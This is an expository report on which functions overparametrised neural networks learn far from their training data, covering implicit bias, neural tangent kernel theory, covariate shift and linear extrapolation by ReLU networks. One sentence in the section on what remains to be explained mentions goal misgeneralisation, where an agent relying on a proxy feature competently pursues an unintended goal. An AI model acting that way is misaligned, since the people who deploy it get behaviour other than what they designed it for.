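# Which function overparametrised neural networks learn far from their training data

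## Why training data leave a network's behaviour elsewhere undetermined

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), and returns an output, such as a score for "cat". The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. One formula therefore stands for a whole family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters. A small example is the two-layer network

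f(x) = w₁ max(0, a₁·x − b₁) + … + wₖ max(0, aₖ·x − bₖ).

Each term is a hidden unit, or neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, a·x, subtracts a threshold b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This operation, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Because it is linear on each side of zero, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the function has a constant slope within each one. Deeper networks pass the outputs of each layer to the next.

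Training sets the parameters. Developers collect n examples, each an input with its correct output, or label, and define a training loss, for instance the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the labels. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the slope ∇L from a small random batch of examples at each step. The loss depends on the function's values at the n training inputs and nowhere else.

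Many networks are overparametrised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly in many different ways. A function that matches every training example exactly is called an interpolant. This report covers which interpolant training produces and how it behaves on inputs unlike the training data.

### Fitting any labels at all

A network can fit its training data exactly with few parameters. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. In their construction, all the hidden units share one direction a, which uses d weights and projects the inputs to separate positions z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ on a line. Another n weights are thresholds that interleave with those positions, so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and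 so on. At z₁ only the first unit is above zero, at z₂ only the first two, and so on. One can then set the n output weights in order, each correcting the error that the earlier units left at its own point.

For example, a network with one input might be trained on three points, at x = 1, 2 and 3, with labels 1, 0 and 1. If its thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, an exact fit requires output weights of 2, −6 and 10, and the network's value at x = 4 is 7. If the last threshold is at 2.9 instead, the last output weight must be 50. The network still fits all three points exactly, but its value at x = 4 is 47.

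The theorem also covers points outside the training set. For any m further inputs and any choice of labels for them, applying the construction to all n + m points gives a network with 2(n + m) + d weights that fits the training data and outputs the chosen labels at the m further inputs.

In practice, ordinary training can fit even random labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on test images, which is about chance. When trained on the true labels with no explicit penalty on complexity, the same architecture again reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on test images. A network can therefore reach zero training error whether or not it has learned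 anything that helps it classify new photographs.

### The argument in one line

Suppose that each input is a list of values +1 or −1 and that the first entry, x₁, happens to equal 1 in every training example. Let f be any interpolant. Then

f(x) + (1 − x₁)D(x)

is also an interpolant, for every function D, because the added term is zero wherever x₁ = 1. Where x₁ = −1 it equals 2D(x). To obtain any behaviour g on that half of the inputs, set D = (g − f)/2. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, use this expression for the simplest case of a region missing from training, and they extend it to any missing region of such inputs by replacing 1 − x₁ with polynomials that vanish on everything the network has seen. In one of their examples three voters decide by majority, and the training data never contain a case in which voters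 1 and 2 both vote no. The term (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)D(x) is then free.

A probe input is one on which two interpolants disagree. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) describe a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs all have a red pixel in the top-left corner. Both "cat or dog" and "cat or dog, with the answer reversed if that pixel is yellow" fit the data, so a photograph with a yellow pixel there is a probe input. A network can represent the second rule almost as easily as the first. They trace the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Simplicity alone does not decide between the two, because it depends on which words are basic. In a language with "grue"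 as a basic word, "green" needs the complicated definition.

The problem also occurs in models with few parameters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fitted a textbook model of an epidemic to simulated early case counts. The model has an infection rate β and an average duration of illness T, but early growth depends only on β − 1/T, so many pairs of values fit equally well. Two such pairs gave peak infections that differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting value of T determined which pair the fitting procedure found.

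### Why same-distribution guarantees do not help

Statistical learning theory has theorems about performance on unseen data, and at first sight they ought to separate the good interpolants from the bad. The classical result, which Aaronson and colleagues restate, concerns a class of yes-or-no rules that contains the true one. It gives a sample size of order

(V/ε) log(1/(δε))

beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits the sample errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

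This guarantee does not determine how overparametrised networks behave far from their training data, for two reasons. First, their VC dimension is typically too large for the available sample, so the bound is vacuous even for ordinary test data, as the random-label experiments demonstrate. Second, and more fundamentally, even a tight bound would apply only to new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, and f and f + (1 − x₁)D have the same error on that distribution for every D. A held-out test set from the same source cannot distinguish them either.

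Aaronson and colleagues extend the guarantee to some cases where the test distribution Q differs from the training distribution P. They define ρ as the smallest ratio of an event's probability under P to its probability under Q, among events with probability at least ε under Q. They show that the theorem still holds if ερ replaces ε in the sample size. If the test distribution only makes some inputs ten times more common, about ten times as much data is enough. But if half the test inputs have x₁ = −1 and no training input does, ρ is zero and no amount of data is enough.

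How far training data determine behaviour elsewhere therefore depends on the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs it can produce. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives two relevant theorems. If there are finitely many candidate rules and every input has some chance of appearing in training, sampling eventually reveals any disagreement between the rules. But in some cases where the support is infinite and still omits some inputs, every learning method, at every sample size, fails by at least a fixed margin on some target rule.

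Avoiding this problem requires an assumption about the rules themselves. Aaronson and colleagues propose sparsity, meaning that the true rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few input features. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, the guarantee carries over however much the other features change. The condition has to cover the learned rule's features because a network could otherwise combine the right feature with one that was constant in training, as in the red pixel case. The theorem therefore helps only if training tends to produce sparse rules, and the data do not determine whether it does.

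### Implicit bias

Gradient descent nevertheless returns one function. The architecture, initialisation and optimiser steer training towards some interpolants rather than others without any explicit penalty, an effect called the implicit bias of the training procedure. Many works, including Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), call it implicit regularisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues for keeping the terms apart, because regularisation gives up some fit to the data for simplicity, whereas an implicit bias selects among functions that all fit perfectly.

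A linear model shows how training data can leave predictions elsewhere undetermined. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training data be the input (1, 1) with label 1 and the input (−1, −1) with label −1. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit both examples exactly. Each gradient step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, which changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and leaves w₁ − w₂ fixed. The prediction at the input (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, so training never changes it. Training from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½) and predicts 0 at (1, −1), while training from (0.9, −0.3) ends at (1.1, −0.1) and predicts 1.2.

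Gradient descent on a linear model that starts at zero finds the minimum-norm interpolant, the one with the shortest weight vector. The final weights must be a combination of the training inputs, and only one interpolant has that form. Any other interpolant differs from it by a vector at right angles to every training input, and so is longer. ReLUs complicate the analysis even in small models. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) works out which solution gradient descent reaches for models of just one or two neurons, on sufficiently high-dimensional data and under further conditions, and compares it with the shortest one. For very wide networks there is a simpler answer, which uses a measure of similarity between inputs called the neural tangent kernel.

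A known bias does not necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error even though the norm of the minimum-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390. Abbe and colleagues add that a bias on an unseen region differs somewhat from the bias theorists use to explain good performance on ordinary test data. A preference could work well inside the support of the training data and badly outside it. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this matters in practice because deployment always brings new kinds of input, on which the biases govern behaviour more than the training loss does.

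### Four meanings of "far"

An out-of-distribution input comes from a distribution other than the training one, but it may still be close to the training data. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) distinguishes the mild case, in which the test distribution has the same support as the training distribution but different frequencies, from the case in which it produces inputs outside that support. Here, only inputs outside the support count as far from the data, and extrapolation means a network's predictions on them. Other writers use these terms in several different senses.

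One way an input can be far from the training data is by having larger entries than any in training, as when a network trained on numbers up to 3 receives 4, or 4,000. The output might then keep rising, bend or level off.

In the example with x₁ = −1, by contrast, the inputs are no larger than the training inputs. The training data leave out a region, which may even lie between regions they cover.

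A new combination of familiar features is a special case of a region missing from the training data. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) illustrates this with images that have two slots, each holding a small figure, or sprite. The training images include every sprite in each slot, but only alongside one base sprite in the other, while the test images include all pairs. The paper calls a problem compositional only if every component of a test input has appeared somewhere in training. This gives a reason to expect a network to succeed that is absent for other missing regions, provided that the network treats the components separately.

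Interpolation and extrapolation also have a geometric meaning, based on the convex hull of a dataset, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three is a filled triangle. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the input lies in the hull and extrapolation if it does not (a usage unrelated to "interpolant"). They point out that in high dimension almost every prediction is extrapolation. For points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball, a 1988 theorem shows that the chance of a new point falling in the hull tends to zero as d grows if there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That threshold is about 11 trillion examples at d = 100, and a CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions.

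Real images are not uniform in a ball and may lie on some simpler surface. Balestriero and colleagues found that such a surface makes new images more likely to fall in the hull of the training images only if it is flat, since even a one-dimensional curve can bend through many dimensions. They also tested the internal features of a trained network. About 92% of CIFAR10 test images lay in the hull of the training images when they used 10 of the 512 feature dimensions, but none did when they used 30.

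Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed part of this, reporting that in the last hidden layer of typical networks most test points do lie in the hull. Both papers still conclude that the hull is a poor guide to accuracy, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training points predicts it better. New test images from the training distribution normally lie outside the hull of the training images, yet networks often do very well on them. A point can also be inside the hull but outside the support of the training data, as 0 is when the training inputs range over [−2, −1] and [1, 2].

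### What remains to be explained

Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that researchers currently observe which extrapolation gradient descent selects after the fact and do not predict it. That is a little too pessimistic for linear models and some idealised networks, as the toy calculation above shows, but it is fair for networks in use. The problem divides into three questions that call for different tools.

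One question is what shape the function takes where inputs are large or a whole region is missing from the training data. Theory can sometimes give a formula. For certain models with yes-or-no inputs, it identifies the minimum-degree interpolant, the function that fits the training data exactly while putting as little weight as possible on products of many input variables.

Training data also leave open which features the network relies on when several coincide in training. The designers intend it to use one feature, such as the animal in a photograph, but the data may contain a proxy feature that matches it every time. If the system is an agent, relying on the proxy can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

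Training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets such things as the initial weights and the order of the examples, can produce networks that behave differently away from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. Accuracy on the photographs with unusual settings was only 26%, so much of the disagreement there was between two wrong answers.

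Language models trained on the same data can differ even more on unfamiliar sentences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data. Their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used training sentences that fit both a rule about grammatical structure and a cruder rule about word order, and test sentences on which the first rule scores 100% and the second 0%. For some mixtures of training data, the scores from 80 runs of a small language model clustered near these two extremes, so few networks scored near the average.

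## Very wide networks as kernel regression

For networks with very wide layers, theory gives an explicit formula for the function that gradient descent finds. The formula relies on the parameters barely moving during training, which makes the network behave like a linear model in its parameters. The earlier argument that gradient descent on a linear model finds the minimum-norm interpolant then applies if we replace the input with the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the similarity measure central to this theory.

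### Deriving the neural tangent kernel

Let θ₀ be the random starting parameters and f₀(x) the network's output at x before training. If the parameters move only slightly, calculus gives the approximation

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the parameters, taken at θ₀. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes with one parameter. The approximation is linear in θ but need not be linear in x, because g(x) can depend nonlinearly on x.

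Now take the training loss to be half the sum of squared errors. Its gradient is the sum over training examples of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)g(xᵢ), and a step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −η times this sum. The output at any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, therefore changes by

−η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If K(x, xᵢ) is large and positive, a step that raises the output at xᵢ also raises it at x. If K(x, xᵢ) is zero, correcting the error at xᵢ does not change the output at x. In the two-weight linear model described earlier, the gradient is the input itself, so K(x, x′) = x·x′. The kernel between (1, −1) and (1, 1) is zero, which is why training never changed the prediction at (1, −1).

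The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network is nearly as simple. Suppose the network has m hidden units and no thresholds, its output weights stay at +1 or −1, and its output is the weighted sum of the units divided by √m. Then K(x, x′) is x·x′ times the fraction of hidden units that are above zero on both inputs. With many units with random weights and an angle of φ degrees between the inputs, that fraction is (180 − φ)/360.

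### Why the kernel stays fixed

Every network has such a kernel at each moment of training. The kernel generally changes as the parameters do, but it changes less in wider networks. In the two-layer network, each hidden unit contributes about 1/√m to the output, so a fixed change in the output requires each unit's weights to move by only about 1/√m. The kernel depends on which units are above zero at each input, and a movement of 1/√m can switch only the units that started about that close to zero, which are roughly a fraction 1/√m of them. Width also makes the initial kernel nearly the same for every random start, because the kernel averages over many units.

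Jacot and colleagues proved a general version for fully connected networks of any depth. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting parameters. In this limit, the kernel also stays constant over any fixed training time. Their proof that it stays constant requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, although they do not think this restriction is essential.

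Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, added a convergence rate. With a small enough learning rate and a kernel matrix that has no zero eigenvalue, the outputs of the network and its linear approximation differ by an amount of order 1/√m throughout training. Their theorem covers only inputs of length at most 1, which limits its use for inputs far from the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, argue that dropping this restriction does not change the infinite-width limit, and they use the limit to study which architectures keep their outputs bounded far from the data.

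In experiments, Lee and colleagues found that a residual network, a common design for image classification, closely tracked its linear approximation on the full CIFAR10 training set when each layer had 1,024 channels. The gap between networks and their approximations shrank with width and grew with the size of the dataset.

Networks trained in the usual way can nevertheless be much more accurate than the infinite-width formula. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau's *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime* compared the two on CIFAR10 using convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. With 3 layers, the kernel predictor reached 49% test accuracy and ordinary SGD reached 60%. With 30 layers the figures were 48% and 75%, and with 300 layers the kernel predictor failed altogether while SGD reached 76%. A fixed kernel therefore leaves out much of what makes these networks work,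 including how their kernels change as they learn features.

### What the convergence theorems prove

A network's training loss is not a convex function of its parameters, so it is not obvious that gradient descent can reach zero loss. In the kernel regime the problem becomes convex, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains. Let u(t) be the list of outputs at the n training inputs after training time t, and y the list of labels. When the steps are very small,

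du/dt = H(t)(y − u),

where H(t) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive number, the training errors shrink exponentially.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that this happens in the two-layer ReLU network above. They assume that all inputs have length 1, that no two are parallel and that the labels are bounded. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix, which is positive under these assumptions. If the number of hidden units is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start,

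‖u(t) − y‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t) ‖u(0) − y‖².

The proof shows that while the weights are near their starting values, H is also near its starting value and the errors shrink quickly. Because the errors shrink quickly, the weights stop before they have moved far.

In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) extended the result to SGD and to deep ReLU, convolutional and residual networks. Their theorem requires some minimum distance between any two training inputs, and a width polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of that distance.

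The required widths are far larger than those used in practice. For 1,000 examples, the factor n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their own polynomials are large and might not apply directly to practical networks. They attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU.

The theorem of Du and colleagues holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, so zero training loss does not by itself imply anything about other inputs, as in the random-label experiments. The proofs are more informative than the theorem because they show that the network stays close to its starting point, where the linear approximation is accurate and one can work out which interpolant the network reaches.

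### The function that training finds

Adding up all the changes that training makes to the output at x gives the fully trained network:

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

X lists the training inputs and Y their labels. Y − f₀(X) lists the network's errors on the training data before training. K(x, X) holds the similarities between x and each training input, which determine how much each correction changes the prediction at x. The inverse matrix K(X, X)⁻¹ accounts for similarities among the training inputs, so that two nearly identical examples do not count twice. If x is the training input xᵢ, then K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹ is a row with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and the formula reduces to yᵢ.

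Some papers, such as the one by Ziomek and colleagues, misprint the last term as f₀(x), the initial output at the new input, instead of f₀(X), the initial outputs at the training inputs. Jacot and colleagues and Hayou and colleagues give the correct form. Both versions fit the training data, but their predictions differ elsewhere. The error does not affect the conclusions of Ziomek and colleagues about the average prediction over random starts, because f₀ averages to zero.

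With a single training example x₁ that has label 1, and f₀ = 0, the formula becomes K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁). For the two-layer ReLU network and inputs of length 1, this equals cos φ × (1 − φ/180), where φ is the angle between x and x₁ in degrees. The prediction is 1 at the example itself, 1/3 at 60 degrees from it, 0 at 90 degrees and −1/6 at 120 degrees. It returns to 0 at the opposite point, −x₁, because no hidden unit is above zero on both x₁ and −x₁.

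When f₀ = 0, the trained network is a minimum-norm interpolant. The linear approximation predicts g(x)·w, where w = θ − θ₀ is the total movement of the parameters. Each step adds a combination of the training gradients g(xᵢ) to w, so the argument for the linear model applies unchanged. If G is the matrix whose rows are the g(xᵢ), the solution is

w = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹Y.

Since GGᵀ = K(X, X), the prediction g(x)·w equals K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Y, which is the formula above with f₀ = 0. Gradient descent thus fits the data while moving the parameters as little as possible. If f₀ is not zero, it finds the interpolant closest to f₀, measured by how far the parameters must move. The architecture determines which functions require little movement, so the trained network predicts well far from its data only if the true rule is one of these functions or close to one.

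### Disagreement between random starts

Write A(x) for K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹, the weights that the formula gives to the training examples. Then

f(x) = A(x)Y + [f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X)].

In the infinite-width limit, A(x)Y is the same in every training run, but the bracketed term depends on the random initialisation. This term is zero at every training input, because training replaces the initial outputs there with the labels. At an input whose kernel value with every training input is zero, the term equals f₀(x), so training leaves the network's prediction there unchanged.

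Lee and colleagues derived how much the predictions vary between runs. If C(x, x′) is the covariance of the initial outputs at two inputs over random starts, the variance of the trained output is

C(x, x) − 2A(x)C(X, x) + A(x)C(X, X)A(x)ᵀ.

With a single training example, this variance is zero at the example. It is about 71% of its value before training at 60 degrees from the example, 100% at 90 degrees, and about 106% at 120 degrees, so training can slightly increase disagreement between runs in some places. Runs still generally disagree most where the data constrain the function least.

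To test the formula, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples. Along the line between two training inputs from different classes, the mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the predicted values throughout training. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of several widths on four points on a circle, using ten random starts at each width. They found distributions similar to the infinite-width prediction even with 50 units per layer.

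Disagreement among copies of a network is therefore a sign that the training data only weakly constrain the prediction for an input. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because every copy shares the term A(x)Y, which may be wrong. Averaging many copies removes the disagreement without adding information about the correct answer. So does scaling down the starting weights so that f₀ is close to zero, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest for a different purpose.

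The image classifiers and BERT models described earlier also disagreed far more on unusual inputs than on typical ones. But they were ordinary trained networks, and this formula does not predict how much they should differ. For example, in the kernel regime the order of the training examples does not affect the function that fits them exactly, because training in any order adds up combinations of the same gradients.

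### Broad patterns first

The kernel also determines the order in which a network learns. Relative to a given training distribution, one can break any target function into patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, called eigenfunctions. Each satisfies

average over x′ of K(x, x′)φⱼ(x′) = λⱼφⱼ(x),

where the average is over the training distribution and the number λⱼ is the pattern's eigenvalue. During training, the part of the error that lies along φⱼ shrinks in proportion to exp(−λⱼt), independently of the other patterns. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore come first. These are typically broad patterns that vary slowly across the inputs, while rapid fluctuations have small eigenvalues. This tendency is known as spectral bias.

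Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue was almost constant across the images, so a network in the kernel regime would correct its average output about 42 times as fast as it learned the next pattern.

If training stops early, the slow patterns remain mostly unlearned. A shortage of data has a similar effect, even when training continues to an exact fit. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated the average prediction over many training sets of size n. This average contains a fraction nλⱼ/(nλⱼ + κ) of each pattern j in the target, where κ is a positive number that depends on the kernel and on n. A pattern is 90% learned when nλⱼ = 9κ and 10% learned when nλⱼ = κ/9.

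The product of any two different eigenfunctions averages to zero on the training distribution, but it may not on another distribution. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 and vary independently in training, and that a model's error is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. The mean squared error in training is then 0.02. In testing, it rises to 0.04 if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, because the two errors reinforce each other, and falls to zero if they are always opposite, because the errors cancel.

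### Error under a changed distribution

Canatar and colleagues turned this observation into a formula for the test error of kernel regression, averaged over training sets, when the test distribution differs from the training one. Let aⱼ be the amount of pattern j in the target, and let vⱼ = κaⱼ/(nλⱼ + κ) be the amount still missing from the average prediction. Let Oⱼₖ be the average of φⱼφₖ over the test distribution, and σ² the variance of any noise in the training labels. Their formula can then take the form

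E = Σⱼₖ vⱼOⱼₖvₖ + [γ′/(1 − γ)] (Σⱼ vⱼ² + σ²),

with γ = n Σⱼ λⱼ²/(nλⱼ + κ)² and γ′ = n Σⱼ Oⱼⱼλⱼ²/(nλⱼ + κ)².

The double sum is the squared error of the average prediction, including the overlaps between patterns. The rest is the error caused by predictions varying from one training set to another. The test distribution affects the formula only through the overlaps Oⱼₖ. If the test distribution matches the training distribution, Oⱼₖ is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, and the formula gives the ordinary test error. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The result applies to networks only in the kernel regime.

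To test the formula, Canatar and colleagues used 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They kept the training distribution uniform over these images and used the formula to search for two ways of reweighting the test images, one to minimise the error and one to maximise it. They then trained ReLU networks with 2,000 units per layer, repeating the experiment 35 times with different random draws. The measured errors closely matched the predictions for both reweightings, and were lower than under uniform testing for the first and higher for the second. This is good evidence for the formula when familiar inputs become more or less common, but it doesn't test predictions far from the data, because every test image also belonged to the training distribution.

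A further calculation by Canatar and colleagues, for linear regression, covers test inputs outside the support of the training data. The inputs have 120 dimensions. The target uses 60 of them and puts almost all of its weight on the first 40. The training inputs vary in only some dimensions, while the test inputs vary in all of them. If training covers only the first 30 dimensions, the error cannot fall below about a quarter of the target's variance, however many examples there are, because the model learns nothing about the dimensions that never varied. If training covers the first 40, the minimum error is only about 0.5% of the variance. With fewer than 60 examples, covering 40 dimensions gave lower error than covering all 60, because the model had fewer dimensions to learn.

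### When overparametrisation helps under covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule that connects inputs to labels stays the same. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) shows that, in a model that can be solved exactly, such a change does less harm when the model has more spare parameters, even though they give it more freedom to go wrong. The model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights keep their random starting values, so only the output weights are trained. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is linear with some noise, and the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units all grow to infinity in fixed proportion.

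In that limit, once the network is overparametrised, adding hidden units never increases the error on the shifted distribution or the gap between shifted and unshifted error. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same and the label noise is not too large, a shift raises the error when it moves variance towards directions in which the training inputs varied little, and lowers it when it does the reverse. Simulations with 512 input dimensions agreed well with the formulas.

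In this limit the model can learn only linear functions of its input. The training inputs vary at least a little in every direction, so the theorem does not cover regions or directions entirely missing from training.

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, studied the minimum-norm interpolant in linear regression and found that the same shift can help or harm depending on the degree of overparametrisation. In their model, the inputs vary a lot in s "signal" directions and very little in many "noise" directions. The shift multiplies the variance of the signal directions by α and that of the noise directions by β. With n examples, the error that comes from fitting noisy labels changes by roughly

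(α − 1)s/n + (β − 1)n/R,

where R is the effective number of noise directions. As R grows, the shift in the noise directions matters less and less.

One simulation used n = 60, s = 10, α = 2 and β = 0.1, so the shift doubled the signal variance and cut the noise variance to a tenth. The expression is zero when R = 324, so the shift should reduce the error when there are fewer noise directions than that and increase it when there are more. This threshold is rough because the formula omits constant factors, but the simulation did show such a reversal. Adding noise directions, and so increasing overparametrisation, lowered the error both with and without the shift, even where it made the shift harmful.

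Mallinar and colleagues found similar effects in photographs. They fitted linear interpolants to two-class CIFAR10 data and altered the test images. Blurring the images reduced their variance and improved accuracy, while adding random noise increased the variance in the noise directions and reduced accuracy. Applying both improved accuracy under severe overparametrisation and reduced it under mild overparametrisation, as the theory predicts.

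They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on synthetic data until the training error was almost zero. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, the networks responded to shifts much as the linear interpolant does. When there were more examples than dimensions, even shifts that should have reduced the error increased it, though by less than shifts that should have increased it. Network width did not affect either result. Deep residual networks trained on CIFAR10 followed the second pattern, as expected, since CIFAR10 has far more training images than input dimensions.

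## How predictions grow or level off far from the data

The kernel formula gives a prediction for every input, including inputs much larger than any in training. As an input moves farther away in a fixed direction, the predictions of a ReLU network in the kernel regime approach a straight line, whose slope depends on that direction and on the training data. With other architectures, the predictions curve or level off.

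### A network with one input

With a single input, the kernel given earlier for a two-layer ReLU network without thresholds is xx′ times the fraction of hidden units that are above zero on both inputs. A unit with a positive weight is above zero for every positive input and for no negative one, and a unit with a negative weight does the reverse. Half the units have positive weights, so

K(x, x′) = xx′/2 if x and x′ have the same sign, and 0 if they have opposite signs.

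Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 2. Averaged over random initialisations, the trained network's prediction is 2K(x, 1)/K(1, 1), which is 2x for positive x and 0 for negative x. Every run learns the same line for positive x. The example has no effect on predictions for negative x, so each run keeps its initial slope there, and these slopes average to zero.

We now add a second example, x = −1 with label −2. The kernel between the two examples is zero, so each determines the predictions on its own side of zero. For negative x the prediction is −2K(x, −1)/K(−1, −1) = −2 × (−x) = 2x, so the network now computes 2x everywhere. A linear model would have needed only the first example, because it uses the same weight on both sides of zero.

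### Straight lines along every ray

The example generalises to any number of dimensions. Without thresholds, multiplying an input x by a positive number t leaves the same units above zero and multiplies K(x, xᵢ) by t for every training input xᵢ. The average prediction is therefore also multiplied by t, so it is exactly linear along each ray from the origin, though the slope can differ between rays.

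With thresholds, the prediction approaches a line instead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved this for a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the kernel regime. For any direction v there is a number βᵥ, which depends on v and the training data, such that for every h > 0

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)]/h → βᵥ as t → ∞.

The gap between the two sides is at most of order 1/t.

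This rate comes from the shrinking fraction of hidden units that still change sign as t grows. At the point tv, a unit with weights a and threshold b receives t(a·v) − b, which changes sign at most once, at t = b/(a·v). If v has length 1 and the weights and thresholds start as standard normal random numbers, the fraction of units that change sign beyond distance t is arctan(1/t)/π, or about 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. The remaining units contribute a fixed set of linear functions. The proof must also rule out a large effect from the units that switch late, since their inputs grow with t. Between t and t + h, a fraction of order h/(t(t + h)) of the units switch. Their effect on the slope is at most about t/h times that fraction, or 1/(t + h), which also vanishes as t grows.

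Any finite ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so it eventually becomes linear along any ray. This does not limit how far out the last bend can be or determine the final slope. The two networks described earlier that fit the points at x = 1, 2 and 3 are both straight beyond x = 3, but one outputs 7 at x = 4 and the other outputs 47. The theorem gives a rate at which the bending decreases, and the kernel formula gives the slope.

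Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary finite networks with a range of depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance, and the predictions became nearly straight almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

A network that behaves this way cannot follow a target that keeps curving. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable hyperparameters, they extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is linear along every ray but not linear overall. They also extrapolated linear targets well under many settings, provided the training data covered enough directions.

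### When the network learns the right line

Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime learns a linear function β·x of a d-dimensional vector x exactly, at every input, from 2d training examples if their inputs are d vectors at right angles to one another and the negatives of those vectors.

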